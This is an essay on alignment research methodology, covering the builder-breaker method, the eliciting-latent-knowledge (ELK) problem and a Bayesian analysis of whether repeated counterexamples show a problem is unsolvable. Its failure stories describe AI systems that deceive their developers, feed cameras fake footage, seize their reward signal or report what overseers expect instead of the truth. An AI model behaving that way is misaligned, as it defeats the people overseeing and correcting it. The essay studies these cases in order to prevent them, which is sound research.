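# When repeated counterexamples show that an alignment problem is unsolvable

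## The builder-breaker method and the question its failures raise

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, even when those systems know more than the people overseeing them. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves and change the training. Other work, including the builder-breaker method, is done on paper. The builder proposes a way to train an AI, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, a hypothetical case that no one can rule out in which the training would produce a dangerous system. If the breaker finds one, the builder repairs the proposal or drops it for another. One person often plays both parts.

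A long run of failures is harder to interpret. If every proposal for years has met a counterexample, the problem may have no solution, it may have one that nobody has found, or it may be stated so loosely that there is no definite answer to whether it can be solved. A researcher who misreads the run either spends years on an impossible problem or abandons work that would have succeeded.

### Propose, break, repair

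Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) is an early account of the method. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worries about "egregiously misaligned" AI, which strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He thinks of a plausible alignment algorithm, then of a plausible story about how it fails, and goes back and forth between the two. A story counts against an algorithm if it ends in egregious misalignment or in an AI that could not compete with the one people would build without the safety measures.

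In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after it takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would rate well. In the failure story, the predictive model is more accurate than the raters' understanding of the world, so the search can find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and feeds them fake footage that rates higher than any real future. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he ruled the algorithm out because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

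The repair was to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. Christiano broke that too, with a story in which the AI learns facts about off-camera events, such as what code a computer is running, through a search far too large to split into pieces that an assistant could handle. His next proposal was to search only among models of the world that a person could understand, but he also had a failure story for the simplest versions of it.

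The breaker has the easier job, because Christiano treats a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". Outsiders can easily mistake such stories for forecasts. Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Researchers claim that reward signals cannot rule this out, but a newcomer could read the alignment literature and conclude that they expect it to happen. Demski also prefers to see the two players as partners, with the breaker guarding against accepting a bad proposal and the builder against rejecting a good one.

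### Why the worst case

Christiano treats alignment as a worst-case problem, so a solution must work in every plausible case, however unlikely. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts nobody yet knows about what kind of thing neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations and how they change with scale. He wants an algorithm that works however those facts turn out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also worry that a strategy that works on human-level AI may break down soon after systems pass that level, and that developers may get neither a clear warning nor enough time to find a replacement.

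Christiano admits that this bar is much higher and may be impossible to reach, but he expects it to let researchers assess many proposals, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice. They can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since a worst-case solution has to work there too. He also expects that an algorithm that survives a wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future AI whose design nobody can yet predict.

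A commenter on the post doubted the gain in speed, since showing that an algorithm works in every plausible case presumably requires understanding its behaviour anyway. Christiano replied that the speed comes earlier, while failure stories are still easy to find, and that research was a long way from running out of them. That seems right, but if the method produces counterexamples easily and confirms a success slowly, a long list of counterexamples partly reflects how easy they are to find.

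A commenter on Demski's post objected more sharply that the method pushes researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions. In the commenter's example, a network first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. The reward might attach to the network's concept of a diamond, so that the network never develops a motive to game the training. Experiments could help show whether this happens, but a breaker's story tempts the researcher to dismiss the whole approach before running them. Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument and can return to an abandoned proposal when the others get stuck. This answer defends a probabilistic version of the game, which Demski also allows. Under Christiano's rules, the builder must make the failure story implausible, and evidence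 that it is unlikely is not enough.

### Two acceptable outcomes

One of the two endings Christiano would accept is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story despite trying hard. He put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. If one is found, developers would build it and see how it works in practice. He expects the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure, not on a proof.

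The other outcome starts when every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas. He then adds detail to the failure stories to check whether any is inconsistent or violates an assumption about the world that an alignment algorithm could fairly rely on. If the stories hold up, he tries to unify them into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition". Such an account would show where the fundamental difficulty lies, and perhaps which extra assumptions about the world any working approach would need.

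Mathematicians have long accepted this pair of endings. David Hilbert told a congress in Paris in 1900 that every definite mathematical problem must end in an answer or in a proof that no solution is possible, a passage that *Hilbert's Challenge* reproduces. He presented this as a conviction that nobody had yet proved. Both of Christiano's endings are weaker. "Nobody can think of a failure story" depends on the researchers as much as on the algorithm, and a story about why alignment could be impossible is still short of a proof. A research programme can therefore go a long time without reaching either ending, with a counterexample to every existing proposal but no argument about the proposals nobody has made yet.

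### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), one piece of the alignment problem, illustrates the method in detail. ELK is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. Christiano and colleagues introduce it with the example of a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and actuators and is too complicated for a person to operate well, so the owners train an AI to run it. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look best.

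A camera can show a diamond on a pedestal when the diamond is gone. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. The predictor must in some sense register the trick to predict correctly what the camera will show afterwards. More cameras would help for a while, but the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues would therefore rather ask the AI. They attach a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

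The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes that people can follow. A weak AI runs the vault, evaluators watch, and they give the right answer because they can see everything that matters. Two very different reporters would do well at this. The honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds in the predictor's computation where the diamond is and puts that into words. The human simulator works out what the evaluators would believe on seeing the video and gives that as its answer. Here is how the two reporters answer the question about the pedestal:

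| What happens in the vault | Part of training? | Evaluators believe | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph that no evaluator notices | No | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters give the same answers in the training cases, so they have the same loss, which is the error score that training reduces, and the data do not favor the honest one. If the evaluators sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies those mistakes. The evaluators cannot add the photograph to the training set with the correct label, because they would have to know that they were looking at a photograph.

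Somebody else might know, however, and one proposal in *Eliciting latent knowledge* relies on that. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and supplies the answers used as training labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, checks them, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe, but the operator labels it as gone. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong and the honest reporter gets it right, so the training data distinguish the two.

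The breaker replies with a better human simulator. It reasons with human concepts as thoroughly as it can, like an observer who patiently checks all hundred flaws rather than hurrying, and so it catches number 9. It misses the operator's trick only where the predictor has missed it too, and in those cases the honest reporter also answers wrongly. The simulator and the honest reporter again give the same answers on every training example. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The honest reporter reports that the diamond is gone, but the improved simulator, which has only human concepts to work with, reports that it is still there.

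The builder next proposes using AI assistants to widen human understanding, and the game continues. Christiano and colleagues go through nine strategies, counting the simple training scheme, and find a difficulty with each. They say that cleverer versions of two of them, a penalty on the reporter's computation time and a penalty on inconsistent answers, might still work. Five years later, ARC was working on the same difficulty with a different approach. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations in training. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

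### What the failures leave open

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to propose strategies, explains that for every training strategy ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite having the knowledge to give better ones. It adds that the space of possible strategies is large and that ARC had explored only a small fraction of it. Finding a counterexample to every proposal tried so far does not show that every possible proposal has one.

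A little notation makes the gap exact. Let *p* stand for a proposal and *w* for a plausible way the world could be.

- The problem is solvable if there is some *p* that avoids the bad outcome in every *w*.
- The problem is unsolvable if for every *p* there is some *w* in which *p* fails.
- After *n* rounds, the researchers know that for each of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ there is some *w* in which it fails.

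The researchers know that every proposal they have tested fails, but the problem is unsolvable only if every possible proposal fails. Showing that takes an argument that also covers the proposals nobody has made, however many failed ones are already on the list.

A commenter on Christiano's post compares the method to a family of computer procedures that can settle whether a solution exists. The program picks a candidate solution, searches for a case that breaks it, and stores that case. It then looks for a new candidate that handles every stored case, and repeats. If no case breaks the current candidate, that candidate is a solution. If no candidate handles all the stored cases, the problem has no solution, because a solution would have to handle them all. Both conclusions require an exhaustive search. Researchers who can't come up with a candidate that handles the stored cases haven't shown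 that none exists, because they haven't checked every possible candidate.

So a run of failures has at least three possible explanations, and the early history of mutual exclusion, a problem in computer science, includes an example of each. In this problem, several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and they coordinate through a variable in shared memory. Lynch (1989) describes this history in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*.

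The formulation may be unsolvable. A formulation is one way of stating a problem, and it specifies the starting conditions, the means a solution may use and the test of success. For example, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard proved that two processes cannot share a resource fairly through a single variable that takes only two values.

The problem may instead be solvable but hard. Lynch and her colleagues tried to prove that *n* processes need about *n* values to guarantee that none is ever locked out, but instead found a complicated algorithm that needs only around *n*/2. They had learned from their failed proofs what features such an algorithm must have.

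The problem statement may also be too vague to have an answer. Before Cremers and Hibbard, papers on mutual exclusion described progress and fairness loosely and used no formal model. Each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem, and "how many values does it take?" was not yet a definite question.

ELK may have been too vaguely defined in 2021, when Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. They thought they could work without one for the time being, because nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better in the counterexamples they had found. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still remarked that the field had lacked a precise formal framework for the problem. Christiano also wrote that the problem statement for worst-case alignment as a whole is "incredibly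 imprecise", since nobody has fixed what makes a failure story plausible or which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on. He did not think this was fatal, since early cryptographers also worked from stories about how somebody might learn a secret before they had formal definitions.

A vague statement can also hide one of the other two explanations, or both. Cremers and Hibbard had to define progress and fairness before they could prove anything, and Lynch reports that this was the hard part of the work. The definitions turned the vague question into two precise ones with opposite answers. Three values are enough for two processes, but two values are not.

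## Checking that each counterexample is real

A list of twenty supposedly broken proposals may contain far fewer than twenty real failures. Some of the failure stories may be self-contradictory, and others may look convincing only because nobody asked for the details. A researcher has to test the stories before drawing conclusions from the list.

### Four checks

The first check is to fill in the details. *My research methodology* does this for the story in which an AI feeds its cameras fake footage. To fool the people rating its plans, the AI might edit some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and send an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker. The fakery might earn a high rating because the AI was designing a computing cluster and the attacker corrupts the benchmarks that its owners use to judge the design. Any of these details could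 have turned out not to make sense.

For ELK, Christiano and colleagues say a counterexample must show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows better. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but a thief replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether the diamond is gone. The builder and the breaker may both leave many details vague, as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect they could formalize it. But if the breaker tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that the breaker has relied too much on intuition.

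The second check is whether the story contradicts itself or known facts. The ELK work requires a test case to be logically consistent and physically possible. Its standard test case is an AI that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Nobody expects a real AI to be so tidy, but Christiano and colleagues keep the case because an AI might reason this way about some things, and it would be odd if a method for getting honest answers worked on a messy AI and failed on a tidy one. The builder can still name a feature of real learning that the tidy case leaves out and demand a test case that includes it.

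A consistent story may still depend on something that an alignment algorithm could fairly assume away. The third check is therefore to name the assumption that would exclude the story, so that other people can dispute that assumption. Christiano is willing to exclude stories in which the AI is too weak to speak a language or to understand roughly what people want. He also mentions the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence.

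One commenter on Christiano's post thinks alignment researchers are far too reluctant to take this step. The commenter blames a habit from machine learning, where designers of learning algorithms usually assume nothing about the function to be learned. The commenter would be willing to assume, for example, that an AI's predictive model is very unlikely to predict that the AI's safety features will stay intact after actions that in fact remove them. Experiments could support that assumption. But it makes the failure story improbable rather than impossible, so a researcher who adopts it is working on an easier version of the problem.

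The fourth check is whether a faulty story still shows the failure after repair. The inconsistency may lie in a detail that the failure does not depend on.

### The AI that simulates atoms

Christiano's third example needed this last check. It was imitative generalization, the proposal to search only among models of the world that a person could understand. Ordinary training looks for any model that predicts the videos well, while this technique looks for one that a person finds plausible and can use to predict the next pixel. The hope is that someone who understands the model well enough to make predictions with it can also tell when a camera has been hacked.

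In the failure story, the AI models the world as atoms and predicts everything else, including human behavior, by simulating the atoms. The training videos are stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the AI can easily read the videos straight off the simulation. It learns to do this without learning anything explicit about how atoms relate to diamonds or people.

A simplified version of the scoring shows why this is a problem. Let *L* be the low-level facts together with the trick for reading off the videos, let *B* be the facts that connect atoms to things people care about, and let *D* be the videos. The search prefers the model with the highest total of prior plausibility and fit to the data:

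- score of *L* alone = log P(*L*) + log P(*D* | *L*)
- score of *L* with *B* = log P(*L* and *B*) + log P(*D* | *L* and *B*)

*L* already predicts the videos, so adding *B* does not improve the fit and the last terms are equal. But P(*L* and *B*) can't be higher than P(*L*) and is normally lower. The search therefore drops *B*, and the person gets a model that predicts every pixel but doesn't help them find the diamond.

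Christiano then noticed, with "a temporary sigh of relief", that the story was inconsistent. The simulation has to include the computer that holds the videos, and a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes itself.

It was temporary because a less extreme story has the same problem. A realistic AI would have to reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than people's, or simply alien to them. The repair works because the calculation above depends only on *B* adding nothing to the predictions, not on *L* being about atoms. Christiano concluded that the failure could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

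The ELK work later used a version of this story against imitative generalization, under the name "ontology mismatch". Christiano and colleagues call mismatches at the level of physics a useful mental picture but an unlikely one, and add that an AI that thought in atoms might be relatively easy to translate. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts can't be described as either higher-level or lower-level than human ones. Such mismatches are much harder to spell out than the physics version.

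Another commenter on Christiano's post doubted that even the original story ended badly. The commenter expected people to notice that the model gave them no information about the things they cared about, and to make the AI search again. This is a good objection because the story stops before anybody acts on the model. The breaker can answer that people who refuse to use the best predictive model will lose to competitors who use it, and that an uncompetitive algorithm also counts as a failure under Christiano's rules. But that is a different kind of failure from the one in the story, and the answer works only if a second search would find nothing better.

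Repairing a counterexample can also weaken it. Christiano and colleagues used an improved human simulator to defeat the proposal to let a trusted operator label the data. They first defined the simulator as a reporter that perfectly draws every possible inference from human concepts. No computer could do that, so they changed it to a reporter that draws the best inferences it can. The weaker simulator still defeated the proposal.

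The same change matters more for the counterexample to penalizing computation time. The breaker wants a case where the simulator takes less computation than the honest reporter. Perfect inference over a person's concepts would take a fixed amount of computation, so if it were feasible, the honest reporter would need more computation than the simulator once the AI was large enough. But perfect inference would include tasks like recovering a message from its encrypted form, which is prohibitively hard. A simulator that only does its best has no such fixed requirement, and the honest reporter may save time by reusing work the AI has already done. The breaker can still say that training might never include an inference hard enough to separate the two. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones and left the approach open, so the proposal should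 not be counted as another broken one.

### How low the bar is

Rohin Shah, who wrote for a newsletter on alignment research, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was strong enough to make him abandon an algorithm and look for another. Around 2016, people were already objecting that iterated amplification, the proposal to give the raters AI assistants, would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. The later story about off-camera facts seemed to Shah to be a clearer and more general form of the same objection, and he asked why it had changed Christiano's mind when the first one hadn't.

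Christiano answered that his rule of treating an approach as plausible until it is proven implausible sets "a pretty low bar". He doubted that iterated amplification had ever been free of failure stories. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. Even in 2021 he did not think it was obvious that the approach must fail, or that anyone had written up very clean arguments against it. He also saw no sharp line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it.

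Because the bar is so low, "broken" can mean very different things. A proposal may be called broken because it fails for a reason anyone can check, or because its own inventor has become pessimistic about it. Another commenter asked whether "plausible" differed from "logically and physically possible". Christiano replied that there is a spectrum and no need to draw the line firmly, since the aim is to reach an algorithm whose best failure story is obviously implausible. This works for a researcher looking for a solution, but it is less helpful to someone who reads the list afterwards, because the stories may not all have met the same standard.

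Shah then showed that, taken literally, the bar allows a counterexample to any alignment algorithm. Suppose developers train a model with some alignment algorithm but fail to foresee a particular circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every case they considered but fails in that circumstance, which then arises. This story is consistent with everything known about the world, whichever algorithm the developers use.

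Christiano said that he starts from roughly that story, then tries to specify the rule and the circumstance and explain why together they lead the AI to kill people. He describes the kind of model that training produced, then tests the story by looking for another model that would have done better in training, because training might well have found that one instead. If the details conflict, he backtracks. A complete story would specify the whole model, perhaps a billion parameters, so he asks a limited number of questions and then accepts that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments.

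That reply points to a more serious problem. If an experienced researcher cannot apply the standard, outsiders cannot easily check whether others applied it well, and the list of failures is only as reliable as the judgment of the few people who wrote it. Any proposal they wrongly rejected also weakens the list as evidence that no solution exists, because that proposal might have been the solution.

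### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, commented to Demski that the method confines researchers to a contorted part of the space of solutions. This happens because every story they accept becomes a requirement that the next proposal must meet. After a few rounds, only elaborate schemes qualify, and the simple ones, in which the danger might never have arisen, have been ruled out.

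In Turner's example of the network rewarded for approaching a diamond, a breaker says the network might learn to aim for good feedback instead, and researchers conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work. Turner would rather they asked which training settings cause that outcome. He agrees that if they had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they should go by today's probabilities. But they usually have time to find out more. For instance, they could look inside the network for the concepts it uses to make decisions and watch which ones the rewards strengthen.

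Demski's reply relies on the probabilistic game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, where the builder claims only that a plan will probably work and states the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker then needs a counterexample that is likely enough to matter. Suppose a plan works if at least one coin in a set lands heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins the builder can ignore it. The builder also has to consider similar counterexamples, because many that are unlikely individually may together be too likely to dismiss.

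Demski also describes the game as a search in which a counterexample lowers the researchers' estimate of a proposal without ruling it out. If the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Demski suspected that Turner had seen people treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to return to earlier proposals, and suggested that the problem was how they played the game. Turner largely agreed, saying that he was criticizing the process as he believed people usually practise it and that he was relying on imperfect memories of his own experience.

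Turner has identified a way for good proposals to get lost, but has not shown how often it happens. Demski has shown that the rules allow researchers to recover those proposals, but not that they do. Neither point settles whether a particular list of failures is sound, but together they suggest asking whether each entry's story depends on something an experiment could check, and whether anybody has checked it.

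Demski is wary of relying on experiments because it is hard to learn about future AI systems by studying current ones. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result when the counterexample involves an AI far more capable than any that exists. It is a weaker reason when the counterexample depends on how networks learn early in training, which Turner wanted to study.

An improbable counterexample still counts when the question is whether a strategy works in the worst case. ARC acknowledges that the situations in its counterexamples may never come up in practice. A list of such counterexamples can be good evidence that no strategy works in every case, but it is weak evidence about whether one would work in most cases.

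### When the breaker rejects too much

A counterexample may not be real if the same objection is raised whatever the builder proposes, as in Shah's story about the unforeseen circumstance. Such a broad objection can still be valid, since a problem is unsolvable only if every proposal fails. But the objection is wrong if it also implies that systems known to work would fail.

Christiano and colleagues set aside one counterexample of this kind, in which a reporter could learn to "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". They were writing in December 2021, so no training data could have ruled this out. But the same was true of every spam filter and translation program then in use, and those did not fail this way when the year changed. Christiano and colleagues expected ordinary regularization, which steers training away from needlessly complicated models, to prevent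 the problem.

The human simulator is harder to dismiss. It too gives right answers throughout training and wrong ones later, but a preference for simple models does not reliably remove it. The simulator's complexity depends on how people think, which doesn't change as the AI grows. The honest reporter has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, and that translation may get more complicated as the AI grows. Past some point the simulator could be simpler than the honest reporter, and a preference for simplicity would then favor the simulator.

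Turner made a similar objection to an argument of Demski's. Demski had suggested that a large enough network already contains, by chance, a part that models the training process, and that training might strengthen that part. Turner replied that the same argument would apply to any loss function, even a perfect one, so no loss function would be safe, and he did not think Demski believed that. Demski's position was narrower. He thought that training would probably have to use information from inside the network, not just its outputs, or else start with a strong enough bias towards models that do not deceive. If the argument only applies to training on outputs alone, the builder can still try other approaches.

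Comparison with working systems also has limits. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. A breaker who argues only that most possible AIs would be dangerous ignores how engineers choose their designs, and could use the same argument to conclude that new bridges will fall. Another commenter replied that engineers can sketch a bridge that stands up, while nobody could yet do the same for a highly capable AI.

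A breaker can also say that today's systems work only because they are not very capable. That may be true, but the breaker should then say which new ability causes the failure. The transistor attack on the vault includes this detail, because the human simulator fails there only once the AI knows some physics that no human does.

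## How much a run of failures should change the odds

Suppose the counterexamples to twenty proposals have all passed the checks, so all twenty proposals have failed. Each failure makes it somewhat less likely that a solution exists. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change from two inputs. The starting probability *s* is the probability that a solution exists, set before counting the failures. The success rate per attempt *q* is the chance that one independent attempt finds a solution, if one exists.

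### The formula

There are two ways to end up with *n* failures:

- A solution exists, and every attempt missed it. One attempt misses with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This route has probability *s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ.
- No solution exists, and every attempt was bound to fail. This route has probability 1 − *s*.

The probability that a solution exists, given the failures, is the first route's share of the total:

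*s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *s*]

If the initial probability of a solution, *s*, is 0.5, the effect of twenty failures depends on *q*, the chance that each attempt would succeed if a solution exists. If *q* is 0.1, a solvable problem has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of remaining unsolved after twenty attempts, and the failures lower the probability of a solution from 50% to about 11%. If *q* is 0.01, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The failures are then roughly what was to be expected, and the probability of a solution drops only to 45%.

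The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The failures multiply the odds that a solution exists by (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so two researchers who disagree about *s* can still agree about how much the failures count. All the figures below start from 50% to make them easy to compare. The record of similar problems in mathematics and cryptography is one guide to a better starting point.

### When nobody knows the success rate

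Nobody knows *q* for an unsolved problem. A researcher can average (1 − *q*)ⁿ over the possible values of *q*, weighting each by how likely it seems, but the result depends heavily on the weights. ARC's contest for ELK strategies drew 197 proposals, so let *n* be 197 and suppose they all failed.

One choice treats all values of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average is then 1/(*n* + 1), or 1/198 for 197 failures, and the probability of a solution falls to about 0.5%. Another spreads *q* evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1, so *q* is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 0.1 and 1. The average is then very close to 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/ln(1,000,000), or 0.58 for the same 197 failures, and the probability of a solution is about 37%.

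| Success rate per attempt, if a solution exists | After 10 failures | After 20 failures | After 197 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 11% | about one in a billion |
| 0.01 | 47% | 45% | 12% |
| Unknown, uniform from 0 to 1 | 8% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Unknown, even on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1 | 44% | 43% | 37% |

The uniform prior is a strong claim, though it looks neutral, because it gives the very first attempt a 50% chance of success. It is the assumption behind the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found 50% implausibly high for a first attempt at building AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It is just as implausible for ELK, and a researcher who starts from it will read a long run of failures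 as close to a refutation of the idea that ELK can be solved.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first attempt directly. In the version he favors, if that chance is 1/*X*, a solvable problem remains unsolved after *n* attempts with probability (*X* − 1)/(*X* − 1 + *n*). Setting *X* to 2 gives the uniform case. His central figure for advanced AI was 1/300 per year of research. Applied to 197 proposals, that figure leaves a 38% probability that a solution exists. A first-attempt chance of 1/100 leaves 25%, and 1/1,000 leaves 46%. These are only illustrations, since a proposal for ELK need not resemble a year of AI research, but they show that the probability is far higher than 0.5% when the first attempt has much less than even odds.

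Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the case for the logarithmic scale in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He wanted a way to set priorities among problems such as fusion power and Goldbach's conjecture, where people do not know even roughly how much effort a solution would take. He takes this to mean that the effort needed has at most a 30% chance of falling between *X* and 10*X*, whatever *X* is. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs form a broad and probably smooth curve, and a flat line is a crude but workable approximation to its middle. With this approximation, every doubling of the total effort has the same chance of solving the problem.

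Cotton-Barratt's flat line describes total effort, while the table describes the success rate per attempt. The two are nearly equivalent because a problem with a success rate of one in a million takes about a million attempts to solve. His formula gives a solvable problem a chance of log(197)/log(1,000,000), or 38%, of being solved within 197 attempts. After 197 failures, the probability of a solution is also 38%, close to the table's 37%. The doubling rule also explains why the last row of the table changes so slowly. Another 197 failures would lower the 37% only to 34%, and reaching 10% would take about 140,000 failures.

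Cotton-Barratt admits that the line can't be flat everywhere, so somebody has to choose where it ends. If the lowest possible success rate is set at one in a thousand, the 37% becomes 15%, and if it is set at one in a billion, it becomes 42%. He also warns that the approximation fails when people know a limit on the difficulty, for instance because a slow, repetitive method would certainly work.

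One reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed the kind of distribution assumed there. The question was about the Pareto distribution, a related curve, but it also applies to the flat line. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) provides some later evidence, from repeated attempts by a family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank as (1 − *q*)ⁿ, as in the formula above. Across problems, however, *q* had a long tail of tiny values, so a few very hard problems kept the average chance of failure from shrinking as fast.

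They also prove that if the density of success rates near zero (the tail) behaves like *q* to the power *b* − 1, the average chance of total failure shrinks like *n* to the power −*b*. The uniform assumption has *b* = 1, and the logarithmic one is the limit as *b* approaches 0. A value halfway between, *b* = 1/2, gives a 6% probability of a solution after 197 failures. All 128 problems had solutions, so they are the right kind of evidence about *q*, which is defined only for solvable problems. But nobody has comparable data for alignment research, and a tail measured on mathematics exercises can't be used to choose a row of the table for ELK.

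### Impossible or only hard

Failures do more than lower the probability of a solution. They also change what a solvable problem would have to be like. The table below splits the logarithmic case at a success rate of one in a thousand:

| | Before any attempts | After 197 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, with a success rate above 1/1,000 | 25% | 6% |
| Solvable, with a success rate below 1/1,000 | 25% | 31% |
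| Unsolvable | 50% | 63% |

After the failures, the first possibility has almost no probability left. The other two have absorbed the rest and remain in nearly the same two-to-one ratio as at the start. The failures are good evidence that the problem is not easy, but they hardly help to distinguish a very hard problem from an impossible one.

The same difficulty arises when some physicists trust a theory partly because nobody has found an alternative to it. The philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under fairly mild assumptions this failure supports the theory, because it suggests that few alternatives exist. The failure also supports the claim that the problem is too hard for current science, and it may support that claim more. They found no general rule for which claim it supports more, since the answer depends on probabilities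 that scientists set by judgment. Their proof assumes that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption.

"Difficulty" in their model includes the scientists' cleverness and tools, and *q* depends on the same things. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) separates three possible causes of a failed run by an AI agent that fixes software: the issue is hard, the model is weak, or that particular run went badly. Programs that predict failure could not tell a bad run from the other two causes. Differences between issues accounted for 64% to 82% of the variation in their scores, so a high score mostly indicated a hard issue and gave little information about the run itself. Repeated runs showed that the same model often solved an issue it had failed before.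 It is harder for alignment researchers to learn whether a failure was just a bad run, because they have no successful attempts at ELK to compare with the failed ones. If a more capable group or AI takes up the problem, its attempts have a different *q*, and the old failures are a poor guide to it.

### Counting ideas instead of proposals

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but 197 proposals for the same problem are unlikely to be independent. People read the same introduction, start from the same examples and submit variations on the same few themes. Ten ways of penalizing a reporter's computation time give ten chances to find the right penalty, but all ten fail if penalizing computation time is the wrong idea.

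Dawid and colleagues apply a similar rule when they count theories, treating two that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, as one. If the 197 proposals amount to ten distinct ideas, the probability rises from 37% to about 44% in the logarithmic case. The increase is larger under the uniform assumption, from 0.5% to 8%.

This treats the other 187 proposals as worthless, which is a little too harsh, because a variant can succeed where a clumsier version of the same idea failed. A model in Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, shows how much variants can add. Wu, an economist, imagines a solver who invents approaches and divides effort among them. Each approach is sound with probability *v*, and effort *K* on a sound approach solves the problem with probability 1 − e^(−λ*K*), where λ measures how fast effort pays off. Wu's problems are either easy or hard.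 If "hard" means impossible, his rule for updating beliefs becomes the formula above, with

*q* = *v*(1 − e^(−λ*K*))

More effort raises the part in brackets towards 1, but it cannot raise *q* above *v*. Suppose a team has ten ideas, each with a 20% chance of being sound, and has worked on each long enough to have a 50% chance of success if the idea is sound. Then *q* is 0.1, and ten failures leave a 26% probability that a solution exists. If the team keeps working on the same ten ideas without success, the probability falls towards about 10% but no lower, because further failures are evidence only that those ten ideas were unsound. For the same reason, the logarithmic figure for 197 proposals built on ten ideas should lie between 37% and 44%.

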